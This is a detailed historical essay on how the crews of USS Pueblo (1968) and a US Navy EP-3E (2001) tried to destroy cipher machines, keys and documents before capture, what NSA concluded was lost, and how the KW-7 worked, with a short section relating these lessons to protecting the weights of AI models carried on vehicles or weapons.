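# Emergency destruction of secret equipment: the captures of USS Pueblo (1968) and a US Navy EP-3E (2001), and what they teach about protecting onboard AI models

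## Cipher machines, keys and what capture exposes

Emergency destruction means destroying or disabling secret equipment and data because an enemy is about to capture them. Armed forces routinely dispose of secret material on a schedule and with proper shredders, but in an emergency a crew has minutes and whatever tools are within reach, sometimes under fire. The captures of USS Pueblo in 1968 and a US Navy EP-3E in 2001 show in unusual detail how such attempts go.

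On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces attacked and boarded USS Pueblo, a small US Navy ship gathering intelligence near the port of Wonsan, according to Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo*. One crewman died, the rest spent eleven months in captivity, and North Korea kept the ship and much of the secret equipment and documents that the crew had tried to destroy.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The EP-3E's pilot landed the damaged plane, with 24 people aboard, at an airfield on China's Hainan Island. In a joint assessment that year, the US Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had thrown out most of the secret settings for their cipher machines but left behind sensitive computers and large volumes of technical data.

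The National Security Agency (NSA) protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones. Its studies of the two losses indicate that in both cases the damage depended more on what kind of material the captors got than on how much.

### The machine and the key

A cipher machine turns readable text into apparently random characters before transmission, and an identical machine at the other end turns it back. The circuits or wheels carry out a fixed procedure, but operators change the key, a secret setting, normally every day. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* of the Pueblo loss describes several ways of entering the key. The ship carried two KW-7 teletype cipher machines, on which operators arranged a plug board according to a printed key list. On the older KL-47 they set rotors from a list, and on the KWR-37, a broadcast receiver, they inserted a card. Such lists, cards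 and tapes are called keying material. Everyone on a network needs the same key on the same day, so there are many copies. Three of the KW-7 lists aboard the Pueblo each existed in 600 copies.

A cipher machine computes c = E(k, m), where m is the message, k the key and c the text sent by radio. Whoever captures the machine learns E and can work out the matching decryption procedure, but does not learn k. The cipher machines aboard the EP-3E used a key of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ settings. A captor trying a billion settings a second would need some 10²² years to try them all. This estimate assumes that nobody finds a mathematical shortcut and that operators use the machine properly, a condition the U.S. Navy and NSA insist on.

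The idea of relying entirely on the key for security is older than the machines and comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English wording reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, and it means that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

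His reason was that the enemy could capture equipment. By "secrecy" he meant the secrecy of a system's physical parts, such as its tables, code dictionaries or apparatus. If many officers carry a secret apparatus, the enemy may capture it in any battle where one of them fights, so an army that depends on keeping it secret can hardly issue it to anyone below the commander-in-chief.

Kerckhoffs was more doubtful about keys than his reputation suggests. Some of his contemporaries held that a mediocre cipher would do, because orders are out of date within three or four hours and correspondents can always change the key. He replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer than a day, and that an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. He made a changeable key part of his third requirement, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should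 count on through a long campaign. Replacing keys is the most important part of his principle after a capture, but Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who cite the principle often forget that part.

General Carter, NSA's director, told a congressional subcommittee in March 1969 that the agency's designers assumed the enemy would get hold of the equipment, and that no key stayed in use for more than 24 hours. His testimony appears in NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a chapter of an official history of the Pueblo affair. A month earlier, the Pentagon's research office had asked whether the Pueblo loss would speed up work on new cipher equipment. Howard Barlow, who ran communications security at NSA, answered that the agency neither needed nor wanted an emergency change of hardware.

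### What one day's key opens

Suppose fifty ships on a network all use the same key, which changes daily, and an enemy listening station has recorded all their traffic since 1 March. On 10 March the enemy captures a working cipher machine without any keying material. Its analysts can now study the design and encrypt test messages, but they still cannot read any of the recordings.

Then a spy brings them the key for 8 March. They enter it on the captured machine, feed in the recordings from that day, and read every recorded message that the fifty ships sent on the network. They still can't read the traffic of 7 and 9 March, because those days had other keys. Nor can they read messages that the station failed to record on the 8th, or messages from other networks, which used their own keys.

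The fleet responds to a capture with supersession, which the US standards agency, NIST, defines as the scheduled or unscheduled replacement of communications security material with a different edition. Here, it means changing the key across the whole network so that the captured copy can't decrypt future messages. This doesn't protect the messages sent on 8 March, because the fleet stopped using that day's key two days ago and the enemy has already recorded the messages.

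Now suppose the enemy had captured both the machine and the key list for all of March, and every ship had switched to a new list at noon on 10 March.

| Keys on the captured list | What the enemy can read | What the switch at noon achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Used keys, 1–9 March | All recorded traffic from those days | Nothing |
| Current key, 10 March | Recorded traffic from that day, up to noon | Protects messages sent after noon |
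| Reserve keys, 11–31 March | Nothing | Makes these keys worthless before their first use |

NSA sorted the Pueblo's keys in the same way. The reserve keys for the ship's main cipher systems exposed no traffic, because the network replaced them in time. The used keys, which should no longer have been aboard, put two months of old messages at risk from anyone who had recorded them. NSA judged that North Korea could not intercept and file traffic on the necessary scale, but that the Soviet Union could, and so might read the messages if it obtained the keys. US Navy practice is therefore to destroy used keys before current and reserve ones, though a crew acting on instinct might well start with the reserve keys.

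Supersession also takes time, and it takes longer when a key has more users. After the EP-3E landed, the United States replaced all the keys at risk within 15 hours, except the worldwide key that military GPS users rely on to authenticate the system's signals. About 250,000 users held that key, and nobody had ever replaced it worldwide in an emergency. The replacement lasted until 12 April. The U.S. Navy and NSA noted that China could in principle have misled GPS users in the meantime, though nobody observed any anomaly. The responsible command's main lesson from earlier operations in Europe had been to give users the next edition of the key before they need it.

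### Hardware, keys, stored information and people

Captured hardware reveals its design. For the KG-14, a device that worked with the KWR-37 to protect broadcasts, NSA estimated that having the machine would save Soviet codebreakers years of working out its logic from intercepted text. The design by itself doesn't decrypt any messages, however. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), signed by deputy director Louis Tordella, puts the threat to future US communications from the lost machines at zero in one paragraph and at "minimal" in another. Tordella worried more that other countries would build American techniques into their own cipher machines, making their messages harder to read. Capture also lets an enemy make immediate use of any key it steals later, because it already understands the machine.

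Keys are the only one of these losses that the owner can make worthless afterwards, and then only for messages not yet sent.

Stored information includes decrypted messages, intercept recordings, manuals, databases and software. A cipher does not protect this material, because the captor gets the content itself. When North Korea seized the Pueblo, it presumably captured the January key for a Navy intelligence broadcast. NSA attached little significance to most of that loss, because the broadcasts of 5 to 23 January were on board in plain text.

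Destruction drills cannot reduce the harm done by what captured crew members know. North Korean electronics specialists questioned the Pueblo's cipher personnel at length. NSA thought that the machine operators had told them little beyond what the captured instructions already showed. The maintenance technicians could explain why a circuit worked as it did, and NSA estimated that their answers saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. The technicians still disclosed nothing that the captors could not eventually have worked out from the hardware or the repair manuals. Their knowledge made the other captured material useful sooner, which is a smaller harm than the loss of a key.

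### Protecting messages and intercepting them

The Pueblo and the EP-3E both carried equipment for communications security, which protects one's own messages, and for signals intelligence. NIST's *communications security* entry covers the measures that keep unauthorized people from learning anything from telecommunications and that ensure messages are authentic, including the physical protection of cipher machines and keys. NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* describes signals intelligence as intelligence derived from the electronic signals of foreign targets, such as their communications, radars and weapons systems.

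Communications security and signals intelligence prepared for capture in opposite ways. U.S. Navy and NSA assessors wrote that communications security planners assume from the day they issue a machine that it will eventually reach the enemy. Signals intelligence relied on what the assessors called a "no compromise" principle, which required people to protect the material at all times and destroy it if capture threatened. If the destruction failed, the material had no other protection. The assessors thought this rule belonged to a period when the secrets were in hardware and on paper, before so much of the capability moved into software.

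Signals intelligence may not have been able to protect its files the way cipher machines are protected, by changing a daily setting. For example, if Chinese officers read a file listing which of their radars the United States can identify, and how, they can alter those radars, and no change of setting would make the file harmless. The owner can still make such a file hard for a captor to read in the first place, and the assessors recommended work on this.

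### Three ways to deny material to a captor

The most reliable way to protect material from capture is to leave it at home. Both crews carried things they had no use for. The Pueblo had four KG-14s and no keys for them, and the EP-3E carried nearly a month's worth of keying material and codebook pages that would not take effect until well after its scheduled landing. Every such item adds to what a crew has to deal with in an emergency.

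The crew can smash, burn or tear up whatever has to be carried on board, or throw it into deep water. How much they destroy depends on the time and tools they have and on the amount of material. Destruction may be only partial, since someone patient enough can reassemble a torn page.

The remaining method is to make the material unreadable while leaving the object whole. For a cipher machine this means zeroizing, which NIST's *zeroize* entry defines as removing the key from cipher equipment or from the device that loads keys into it. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* also gives a broader sense, more useful for computers, that covers any electronically stored data. The EP-3E's crew zeroized the sixteen cipher devices that stayed on the plane. The process overwrites the memory that holds the key several times with ones and zeros. The U.S. Navy and NSA rated it 100 percent effective,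 although the machines remained intact. Cryptographic erase applies the same idea to stored files. NIST's *CE* entry defines it as erasing the key to encrypted data so that nobody can feasibly recover the contents.

### Model weights and onboard models

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model performs its task. Fairly ordinary software combines these numbers with an input, such as a camera image, to produce an output. Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without repeating the training. Many models run on distant servers, and their users never hold the weights. An onboard model runs on the vehicle, aircraft or weapon that uses it, so it keeps working when the radio link fails, but whoever captures the machine also gets the weights. In the terms used for the Pueblo and the EP-3E,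 weights are stored information. Even if their owner puts a better model into service the next day, the captured copy works as well as before. Encrypting the weights helps only if the captor does not also get the key.

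## USS Pueblo, January 1968: what the crew destroyed and what was captured

The Pueblo left the US naval base at Sasebo, Japan, on 10 January 1968, Greenwich time, for its first intelligence patrol. Its crew was to watch naval activity around four North Korean ports, locate coastal radars, look for Soviet warships in the Tsushima Strait, and find out how the Communist governments would react to an intelligence ship working openly near their coasts. According to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*, from 12 to 22 January the ship kept radio silence and did not report its position to any US naval authority.

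The U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat* describes the Pueblo as a 176-foot ship with 83 people aboard, two machine guns that tended to jam, and no American warships or jets to protect it. The ship had no system for destroying secrets quickly, and the crew had fire axes, sledgehammers, two slow paper shredders and a small incinerator.

On 23 January, North Korean warships closed in near the port of Wonsan. Commander Bucher, the captain, turned for the open sea, but his ship was too slow to escape, and the warships opened fire with cannon and machine guns, according to the National Security Archive. The bridge had told the crew fairly early to prepare for emergency destruction, but gave the order to begin only after the first shots. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo* covers only the cipher machines, keys and related papers, but it gives enough time intervals from the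 crew's debriefings to reconstruct what followed.

| Minutes after the order | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bridge orders emergency destruction after the first small-arms fire. Men in the intelligence spaces have already been at work for five or six minutes |
| 10–15 | Destruction begins at the safes that hold most of the keys |
| 25–35 | Gunfire wounds several men, Fireman Duane Hodges mortally. The destruction of keys almost stops |
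| 55–65 | The North Koreans board |

Roughly an hour passed between the order and the boarding. NSA estimated that the crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines and effectively spent only 10 to 15 minutes on keys and cryptographic documents.

### The cipher machines

The Pueblo carried ten cipher machines in a compartment called the crypto room. The crew threw none of them into the sea. They threw a few circuit boards, which nobody could identify afterwards, out of a porthole. The rest of the wreckage stayed on the deck, where the North Koreans could collect it.

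| Machine | Number aboard | Use | Condition at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-47 | 1 | Encrypting messages before transmission | Badly smashed, rotors broken |
| KW-7 | 2 | Encrypting teletype links | One smashed, one repairable |
| KWR-37 | 3 | Receiving the Navy's intelligence broadcast | Secret boards battered, one drawer and cabinet almost intact |
| KG-14 | 4 | Fleet broadcasts, together with the KWR-37 | Boards stripped, two machines otherwise in very good condition |

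The men spent 15 to 20 minutes breaking up the KL-47, an electromechanical cipher machine that scrambles each letter with wired wheels called rotors. They used a sledgehammer and a fire axe on the keyboard, the printer and the unit that turns the rotors. They also smashed four sets of rotors and in some cases cut the wiring apart. They destroyed no other machine as thoroughly. NSA thought an enemy could still work out how the machine operated and possibly rebuild it, but would find it very difficult to make a working set of rotors from the pieces.

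The KL-47 was also the machine whose loss mattered least. Many thousands had been in use around the world for more than a decade, and NSA considered it almost certain that the Soviet Union already knew the design. In recent operations Soviet agents had tried to get rotors and key lists but had shown no interest in the machine itself. It was therefore well worth breaking the rotors, but probably not worth flattening the keyboard.

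The crew lifted the first KW-7 off its mount, set it on the deck and pulled out the circuit boards. They knocked the modules, the small units that carry the components, off the boards but did nothing more to either. Someone punched holes all over the front panel with the point of a fire axe. Nobody took off the bottom cover or cut the wiring harnesses.

The men attacked the second KW-7 last of everything in the room, when the North Koreans were already aboard. They could not find a sledgehammer, an axe or a chipping hammer. They threw most of the boards against the opposite wall with the modules still attached, and pulled at the patch cords, probably without breaking any. They smashed the plug boards but left the chassis undamaged. One crewman believed that the North Koreans could get this machine running again, apart from the plug boards.

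The crew left two boards, labelled A1 and A2, in place in both KW-7s. These boards held the logic for combining keys and stages of the shift registers, which are circuits that step a pattern of binary digits along to produce a stream of key. They were among the least damaged, and an analyst trying to understand the KW-7 would have wanted to see them in particular.

The KWR-37s were damaged somewhat more. The men pulled out all the secret boards, piled them on the deck and hit them with a sledgehammer and an axe. The room was too crowded to swing either tool properly, so they switched to a chipping hammer. They broke some boards with a ballpeen hammer on the raised sill of the doorway. They left the unclassified parts alone.

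Each KWR-37 card reader also held a wired insert called a CRIB, which only US users had. The CRIB was secret, like the daily key card, and an eavesdropper could read the traffic immediately only with both. The crew pounded the three CRIBs, peeled the printed wiring off its metal backing, and pounded both parts again. In February 1969, NSA staff followed the crew's descriptions to do the same to three identical CRIBs, then reassembled all three in about 30 minutes.

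The crew removed every board from the four KG-14s and knocked off the modules with small hammers. They hit the closed card readers of the upper two machines with a sledgehammer but left those of the lower two alone. All four power supplies and two complete chassis and front panels survived. Nobody could confirm that any particular secret part of a KG-14 had been destroyed.

NSA's re-enactment also showed why hammering the boards achieved so little. Staff hit one board each from a KW-7, a KWR-37 and a KG-14 with a chipping hammer and a sledgehammer. The modules came off easily, but the boards underneath were extremely hard to break. The crew had removed the easily detached parts, but most of the secret remained in the boards' printed wiring, which shows which component connects to which and so reveals the machine's logic.

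The crew also left the ship's spare parts intact, in repair kits for the KW-7, the KWR-37 and the KG-14. Two of the kits were under the position of the operator who was maintaining the radio link with Kami Seya, a US station in Japan, and nobody could reach them without disturbing him. NSA judged it "highly probable" that North Korea could use these spares and the undamaged boards to assemble at least one working KW-7, one KWR-37 and one KG-14.

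A captor can combine the surviving parts of several identical machines into a working one, so a crew that wants to prevent this has to destroy the same part in every unit aboard and in the spares box. The Pueblo's crew left one KW-7 chassis and one box of spares intact, which undid much of their effort to destroy the first KW-7.

The crew did little damage to the radio and radar receivers used for signals intelligence. NSA estimated that they put about 5 percent of this equipment beyond repair. Eleven men worked in the intelligence spaces at various times, with few tools and little room. They began by beating in the receivers' front panels, which jammed the units in their racks. When they noticed that the insides were mostly unharmed, they tried to pull the units out and failed. NSA thought the destruction had made little difference, because the individual receivers were not secret. The secret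 information was how the receivers were combined and which targets they were assigned, and North Korea could learn this from captured manuals and the crew.

### The keys and the papers

Most of the keys were in safes in a passageway outside the officers' wardroom. The ship's emergency destruction plan assigned nobody to these safes. Their custodian was in the intelligence spaces when the order came and stayed there for about ten minutes.

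Meanwhile, technicians in the intelligence spaces tried to burn papers in ordinary Navy waste cans. The compartment had too little ventilation, and the smoke forced them to stop. They moved the cans to the open deck, a few feet from the safes, where they were exposed to North Korean gunfire.

The custodian later told debriefers that he had taken all the key lists out of the safe and burned them himself. But NSA found that other men described destroying white envelopes, probably containing key lists, well after the time he gave. He also left two bags of material on the deck, and nobody threw them overboard.

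Several sailors with battle stations nearby came to help. Most did not normally have access to the intelligence spaces, and none of the men at the safes could tell one cryptographic document from another. Duane Hodges was one of the most active. The work lasted 15 to 20 minutes, with papers burning for about ten of them. It nearly stopped when gunfire wounded Hodges and several others. About half an hour remained before the boarding, but the men never effectively resumed the work.

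When NSA asked the crew what they had destroyed, they recalled items such as a booklet of key cards, two long gray paperbacks and a couple of key lists. NSA could not match most of these to its inventory, so it presumed that North Korea had captured every document whose capture it could not rule out. An owner deciding which keys to replace has to presume this, but doing so probably overstates the loss. For example, NSA estimated that the crew had destroyed between four and eight of 13 pads of one-time key.

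NSA could confirm the destruction of only three documents, which were the January editions of a number code, an authentication system and a system for encrypting radio call signs. Men in the radio shack tied them to a toolbox and threw it overboard. Such systems protect tactical messages for only a very short time, so these documents were among the least valuable on the ship.

North Korea may have recovered even these. In August 1968 the CIA reported that North Korean divers had retrieved gear the crew had thrown overboard, according to Station HYPO, a website on naval cryptology that reprints part of Jack Cheevers's book *Act of War*. It is unclear whether this included the toolbox. Throwing things into the sea protects them only if the water is deep enough, and the order for this patrol had warned of relatively shallow waters.

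The seven maintenance manuals stood on a shelf behind a workbench because the crypto room had no space for them. Three technicians tore up three or three and a half of them, dropped the strips on the floor, and burned nothing. NSA assumed that the North Koreans had reassembled the torn manuals. At least two of the three KW-7 volumes were probably never torn, since an interrogator later showed a crewman pages from both.

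The ship also carried eleven general publications on how the US Navy manages its ciphers. They listed which key belonged to which network, when each edition came into force, who held it and where the Navy stored the reserve copies. This information could not decrypt a message, but NSA expected attempts to steal American keys to become more systematic because a spy service could now use the lists to choose its targets.

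The ship also carried about 400 signals intelligence documents and some 90 descriptions of what US intelligence still wanted to learn about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese targets. NSA found that some of these papers were not kept in safes or files because the crew treated the whole area as secure. The men packed nearly everything from the administrative office into weighted bags and, when these ran out, into laundry bags and mattress covers. According to Station HYPO, the crew intended to drop the bags in water 100 fathoms (about 180 metres) deep, which the ship never reached. Only one bag went overboard, and the North Koreans retrieved it.

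The loss of the ship's file of messages from the Navy's western Pacific intelligence broadcast, about 8,000 by Cheevers's count, was serious in itself. NSA reviewed about 3,500 of these messages for what they revealed about American work against North Vietnam. They gave a complete and accurate picture of how the United States collected signals across Southeast Asia. The Pueblo did not need this information to study North Korean radars, but it had the file because it was required to monitor the broadcast and keep past messages.

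North Korea publicized captured intelligence documents around the world but kept the cipher material out of sight. NSA took this as a sign that the captors understood the material's value and wanted to hide how much they had learned. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) reports that North Korea later displayed the ship at a war museum in Pyongyang.

### How long complete destruction would have taken

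NSA's assessors counted the documents but did not weigh them, so the crew's own pace is the best basis for estimating how long it would have taken to destroy them all. The assessors concluded that North Korea obtained 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents after the crew had spent 20 to 40 minutes destroying them. Complete destruction would therefore have taken between 40 minutes, if the crew destroyed half the documents in 20 minutes, and 200 minutes, if they destroyed a fifth in 40. The midpoints of the two ranges give about 85 minutes.

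The estimates of how long destruction would have taken vary this widely because NSA did not know how much torn paper the North Koreans could piece together. The short estimate more or less assumes that tearing paper is enough to destroy it. If only burning counts, the longer estimates are more realistic, and the crew did not have that much time. According to Station HYPO, the crew also didn't use the two shredders.

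The key cards came in books of 34. In about ten minutes of burning, the men destroyed two books and probably part of a third. NSA gives the total aboard as 36 books, but its inventory lists 36 books of expired cards alone. The six books that the ship was supposed to carry were additional, so the true total was probably 42.

If the men burned two and a half books every ten minutes, they would have needed 24 minutes to burn the six authorized books and 168 minutes to burn all 42. This estimate is rough because the same fires were consuming other papers, and a crew that burned only key cards might have gone faster. At that rate, the hour between the order and the boarding was enough time to burn the six authorized books but far too little to burn all 42.

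### Keys that should have been ashore or in ashes

On 4 January, the commander of US naval forces in Japan ordered the Pueblo to leave behind all registered cryptographic material beyond a specified list, keeping only the current keys and two months of reserves. The crew put a great deal ashore at Sasebo, but they mostly removed keys that the Navy could still have replaced after a capture, and took to sea keys for messages that had already been sent. For one worldwide KL-47 key list, for instance, they unloaded five later editions and kept the one for November 1967.

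Navy rules required the custodian to destroy expired keys by the 15th of the following month. The November keys were due for destruction by 15 December and the December keys by 15 January, when the ship was already on patrol. The Navy's central office had mailed the ship a list authorizing the destruction, but the Post Office returned it as undeliverable. The missing list hardly excuses the custodian, because the rules required him to go ahead if none arrived. The rules were less clear about whether he could burn the keys before the 15th. NSA noted that the Navy's practice of authorizing destruction on that date seemed to forbid doing it earlier, while most of the written instructions allowed him to finish "as soon as possible thereafter."

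Officials in Washington assumed that the custodian had followed the rules. They learned otherwise only when they debriefed the crew in San Diego in December 1968 and January 1969. So for about eleven months, no national authority reviewed the November and December messages to see what an enemy might have read.

The exposed traffic came from networks across the Pacific and beyond, and most of it had nothing to do with the Pueblo's patrol:

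| Expired keys aboard | Period | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fleet broadcasts on the KW-37 system | November | About 65,000 |
| Eight fleet broadcasts on the KG-14 | November | About 21,000 |
| Western Pacific intelligence broadcast on the KW-37 system | November and December | 13,000–14,000 a month |
| KL-47 networks, twelve in November and three in December | November and December | 3,344 and 780 |
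| KW-7 networks, five in November and two in December | November and December | No count. The Navy called the volume "high" on four networks and "low" on one |

Excluding the KW-7 networks, the total is about 117,000 messages. The fleet broadcasts carried operational, supply and administrative messages to ships, classified up to Secret. They went out from stations in Vietnam, the Philippines, Japan, Hawaii, California and Australia, and from a ship at sea. The intelligence broadcast was Top Secret. Some of the KL-47 lists belonged jointly to the Army, Navy and Air Force, and one of these also belonged to the CIA and NSA. Keys for January exposed further messages sent on two KW-7 and three KL-47 networks up to January 24, when the users received orders to stop.

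To read a KG-14 broadcast, an eavesdropper also needed a recording of the KW-37 transmission that controlled it. Only the Soviet Union was likely to have such recordings, so the exposure depended mainly on whether the Soviets obtained the keys.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The National Security Archive reports that a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow a few days after the seizure with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which US officials speculated came from the Pueblo. In 1969 NSA had no firm evidence that North Korea had shared the captured documents, but thought it reasonable to assume that it had or would. Cheevers, in Station HYPO's extract, cites NSA sources who said that Soviet technicians examined material from the ship immediately after the seizure. None of this proves that anyone matched the November keys to recorded messages.

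There was surplus equipment too. The ship needed two KWR-37s and carried three, and its only keys for the four KG-14s were the expired ones from November. In this case the crew had followed orders, as the command in Japan had told the ship to keep all four machines while removing their current keys and their maintenance manual. (The manual stayed aboard anyway.)

NSA's list of equipment for high-risk areas included the KL-47 and the KW-7, but not the KWR-37 or the KG-14. Anyone who wanted to take unlisted machines was supposed to ask NSA first, and NSA never received a request for these two. However, a Navy publication allowed both on hazardous missions "if deemed necessary," so the ship's superiors could cite a Navy rule for carrying them.

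The ship carried too many signals intelligence papers for several reasons. NSA found that many offices had supplied it independently, each overestimating what the mission required, and that some documents were aboard in multiple copies. Because the Pueblo was the crew's permanent posting, men had also brought workbooks from earlier assignments and secret study material for promotion exams, and their personnel records were aboard. The North Koreans used these papers to decide what to ask each man.

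### Praise and blame

In early 1969, NSA's cryptographic assessors called the crew's attempt to destroy the cipher machines "a very concentrated and noteworthy effort" given the short time and the tools available. But in its overall assessment, also from early 1969, NSA described the emergency destruction as highly disorganized and carried out "in almost total confusion."

The assessors differed largely because they were judging different work. The praise is for the few men who took the cipher machines apart in the crypto room. They knew the equipment, removed the secret boards first from the KWR-37s, and kept working after the North Koreans had boarded. The criticism is of the work on the intelligence documents and receivers, where there were more men but they had less idea of what to do first. Both assessments found that the main causes of the failures predated the attack. The men had never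 practised emergency destruction, and their tools did not suit the size or strength of what they had to destroy.

Lieutenant Steve Harris, who led the intelligence detachment, spent the attack supervising the radio messages to Kami Seya because senior officers were following them closely. "I didn't pay any attention to the emergency destruction," he admitted, in a passage that Station HYPO reprints. NSA faulted him for not drilling his men. It also faulted Bucher for not making sure his men knew what to do without a rapid-destruction system. Bucher had tried to get one for the ship in both the United States and Japan.

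NSA had a stake in how the loss was explained. According to a chapter of NSA's official history, its director, General Carter, told his staff on 7 February 1969 that people were looking for a scapegoat and that the agency was a likely target, and he wanted to approve every answer about the Pueblo. An assessment that blamed expired keys and missing drills, both Navy responsibilities, suited the agency, but the debriefings support it in detail. NSA also acknowledged that the loss was worse because many suppliers had given the ship intelligence documents.

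The cryptographic assessors' most favourable conclusion was that the damage to US cryptography would have been "negligible" if the ship had carried only authorized material and the crew had been drilled. This is plausible for the keys, because the ship needed so few. But the authorized list included all ten cipher machines and their spares, and drills would not have made the circuit boards easier to break. For the machines, the conclusion holds only because their designers had planned for capture. It does not cover the signals intelligence documents.

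Estimates of the overall loss rose as the debriefings went on. NSA's general counsel, Banner, noted in *Testimony of the Director Concerning the Pueblo* (1969) that by early January 1969 the worst case Carter had earlier described to Congress seemed to have come true. In February a Navy officer gave the new defense leadership a "quick and dirty" estimate that 80 percent had been compromised, the upper end of NSA's own range. The Secretary of Defense and his deputy both replied that damage assessment was NSA's job. About two weeks later, Carter warned the deputy secretary that the damage might be even greater than Carter had first told him.

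Later writers at NSA were even harsher. According to Station HYPO, one called the seizure "everyone's worst nightmare," and a 1995 study described North Korea's acquisition of the cipher machines as an intelligence coup without modern parallel. Both judgments concern the size of the loss and do not contradict the praise for the men in the crypto room.

A Navy court of inquiry recommended courts-martial for Bucher and Harris. The commander of the Pacific Fleet reduced the recommended punishment to letters of reprimand, and on 6 May 1969 Secretary of the Navy John Chafee dismissed the charges against all the officers concerned, according to NSA's history. Chafee thought Bucher, Harris and a third officer from the ship had suffered enough, and he blamed the ship's predicament on an assumption, shared at every level of command, that nobody would seize a sovereign ship on the high seas in peacetime.

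## The captured KW-7 and the keys sold by John Walker

The North Koreans could probably assemble a working KW-7 from what the Pueblo's crew left behind, but they had no usable keys for messages sent after 24 January 1968. NSA's assessors relied on this lack of keys when they judged the loss in February 1969. By then, according to most accounts, a US Navy warrant officer named John Walker had been selling keys to the Soviet Union for more than a year.

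### How the KW-7 worked

NSA developed the KW-7 around 1960, and Honeywell built an estimated 38,000 over the next twenty years, according to Crypto Museum's *KW-7*. The machine weighed about 40 kilograms and connected a teleprinter to a telegraph line or a radio. The US armed forces, NATO and several European foreign ministries used it. In 1969 NSA called it probably the best machine in the world for encrypting tactical teletype messages.

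A teleprinter represents each character by five binary digits, or bits. The KW-7 produced a stream of bits called the key stream and added it to the message bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The machine transmitted c = m ⊕ s, where m is a message bit, s is the key-stream bit produced at the same moment, and ⊕ is this addition. For example, the message bits 10110 and the key-stream bits 01101 give 11011. The receiving KW-7 produced the same key stream and added it again, which turned 11011 back into 10110.

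The machine's security therefore depended on how it produced the key stream. At its core was a shift register, a row of 39 electronic cells holding one bit each. At every step the bits moved one cell along, and the sum of the bits from cells 35 and 39 filled the first cell:

b(t) = b(t − 35) ⊕ b(t − 39)

The register held the same pattern of ones and zeros at the start of every message, so anyone who knew the design knew the pattern. On its own, such a register would make a very weak cipher, because anyone who knows the formula and 39 successive bits of the output can calculate all the bits that follow.

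The plugboard made the output depend on the day's key. Following a printed key list, operators ran 30 cords between the register's first 31 cells and the inputs of five combining circuits, leaving one socket empty. Each circuit took in six bits and produced one. If the same socket always stayed empty, as Crypto Museum describes, there were 30 × 29 × … × 1 ways to plug the cords, or about 2.7 × 10³². At a billion tries a second, trying them all would take a captor more than 10¹⁵ years.

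The designers also made mathematical shortcuts harder to find. Two of the combining circuits occasionally made the register miss a step, which disturbed the formula's simple pattern. A separate five-cell register fed recently encrypted bits back into the key stream. Before each message, the machine sent a run of random characters generated from a diode's electrical noise. These brought the sending and receiving machines to a new common state, so two messages on the same day did not use the same key stream. Crypto Museum calls this description provisional. It is based on John Savard's reconstruction of the circuit from the first volume of the KW-7's repair manual, which the US government declassified in 2009.

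To read a KW-7 message, a captor needed a KW-7 or an equivalent circuit, the key (the plugboard setting for that network and day), and a recording of the transmission, probably including the random characters at the start. The Soviet Union was already recording American traffic on a large scale, so once it had a machine, it lacked only the key.

According to Proc in *KW-7 (Orestes)*, operators of the early KW-7 needed 10 to 15 minutes to set the key by plugging in cords and fitting them under the cover, a job many called "basket weaving." A later version had a removable block that they could wire in advance and swap in moments. The Pueblo carried four of these blocks for its two machines.

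The patch cords may also explain why the Pueblo's crew left two of the most revealing circuit boards in both KW-7s. According to Crypto Museum, the two front boards come out only after every plug is out of the plugboard. These are probably the boards the crew left, since NSA described the patch cords as attached to them.

### NSA's judgement in 1969

NSA concluded that the captured machines gave North Korea, the Soviet Union and China "no appreciable advantage" in reading American messages, beyond a clear understanding of how the ciphers worked. The agency had designed the KW-7 for forward units and expected the enemy to capture some. It had given the design, or was giving it, to every NATO country, and Australia and New Zealand also had it. US forces had already lost eight KW-7s in Southeast Asia, and NSA presumed four of them compromised. If the Pueblo loss required new hardware, those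 earlier losses arguably had too. The agency therefore told the Pentagon it wanted no emergency replacement.

The assessors knew that the argument works only if the captor has no keys. They called an enemy's acquisition of the keys "a contingency which while unlikely, must be recognized as a possibility," and took it seriously because North Korea had captured general cipher publications.

Of those who might steal keys, the assessors discussed North Korea in most detail. They thought it might try "subversion or physical penetration," but expected limited money and technology to hold it back for some time. They called the contingency unlikely even though they had noted recent Soviet attempts to get KL-47 key lists and so knew that a much more capable enemy was already looking for keys. They did not estimate how many people could copy a key list or how likely the Navy was to notice.

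### What the technicians told their interrogators

The captors still had to work out how the circuits functioned. Questioning the Pueblo's technicians saved them an estimated three to six months. NSA's account of the sessions shows why the technicians found it hard to withhold information.

At his first interrogation, one technician drew diagrams of the KW-7 that left out many details and contained errors, which the interrogators did not notice. Later a North Korean electronics expert, whom NSA's report describes as "sharp," pointed out the mistakes and told him to draw better ones. When the technician claimed to remember little about the circuits that generated the key stream, the expert produced the logic diagrams from a captured repair manual and had him explain the symbols. The technician also sketched a key list and explained how and when operators changed the key. Another crewman described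 how they wired the plug boards from the list.

If the crew had destroyed the manuals, the technician could have kept claiming a poor memory for longer. The manuals also let the expert check his answers. The KL-47 operators faced equally detailed questions, down to the position of every key on the keyboard. When the man questioned about the KWR-37 explained basic electronics, the expert would interrupt to say he already knew it.

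The expert once showed the KW-7 technician a page of troubleshooting instructions and a printout that differed from the one in the manual. He asked what was wrong with a KW-7 that produced such a printout, and the technician did not help him. The question may have been hypothetical, but it would also make sense if someone had a reassembled KW-7 running and was trying to find a fault in it.

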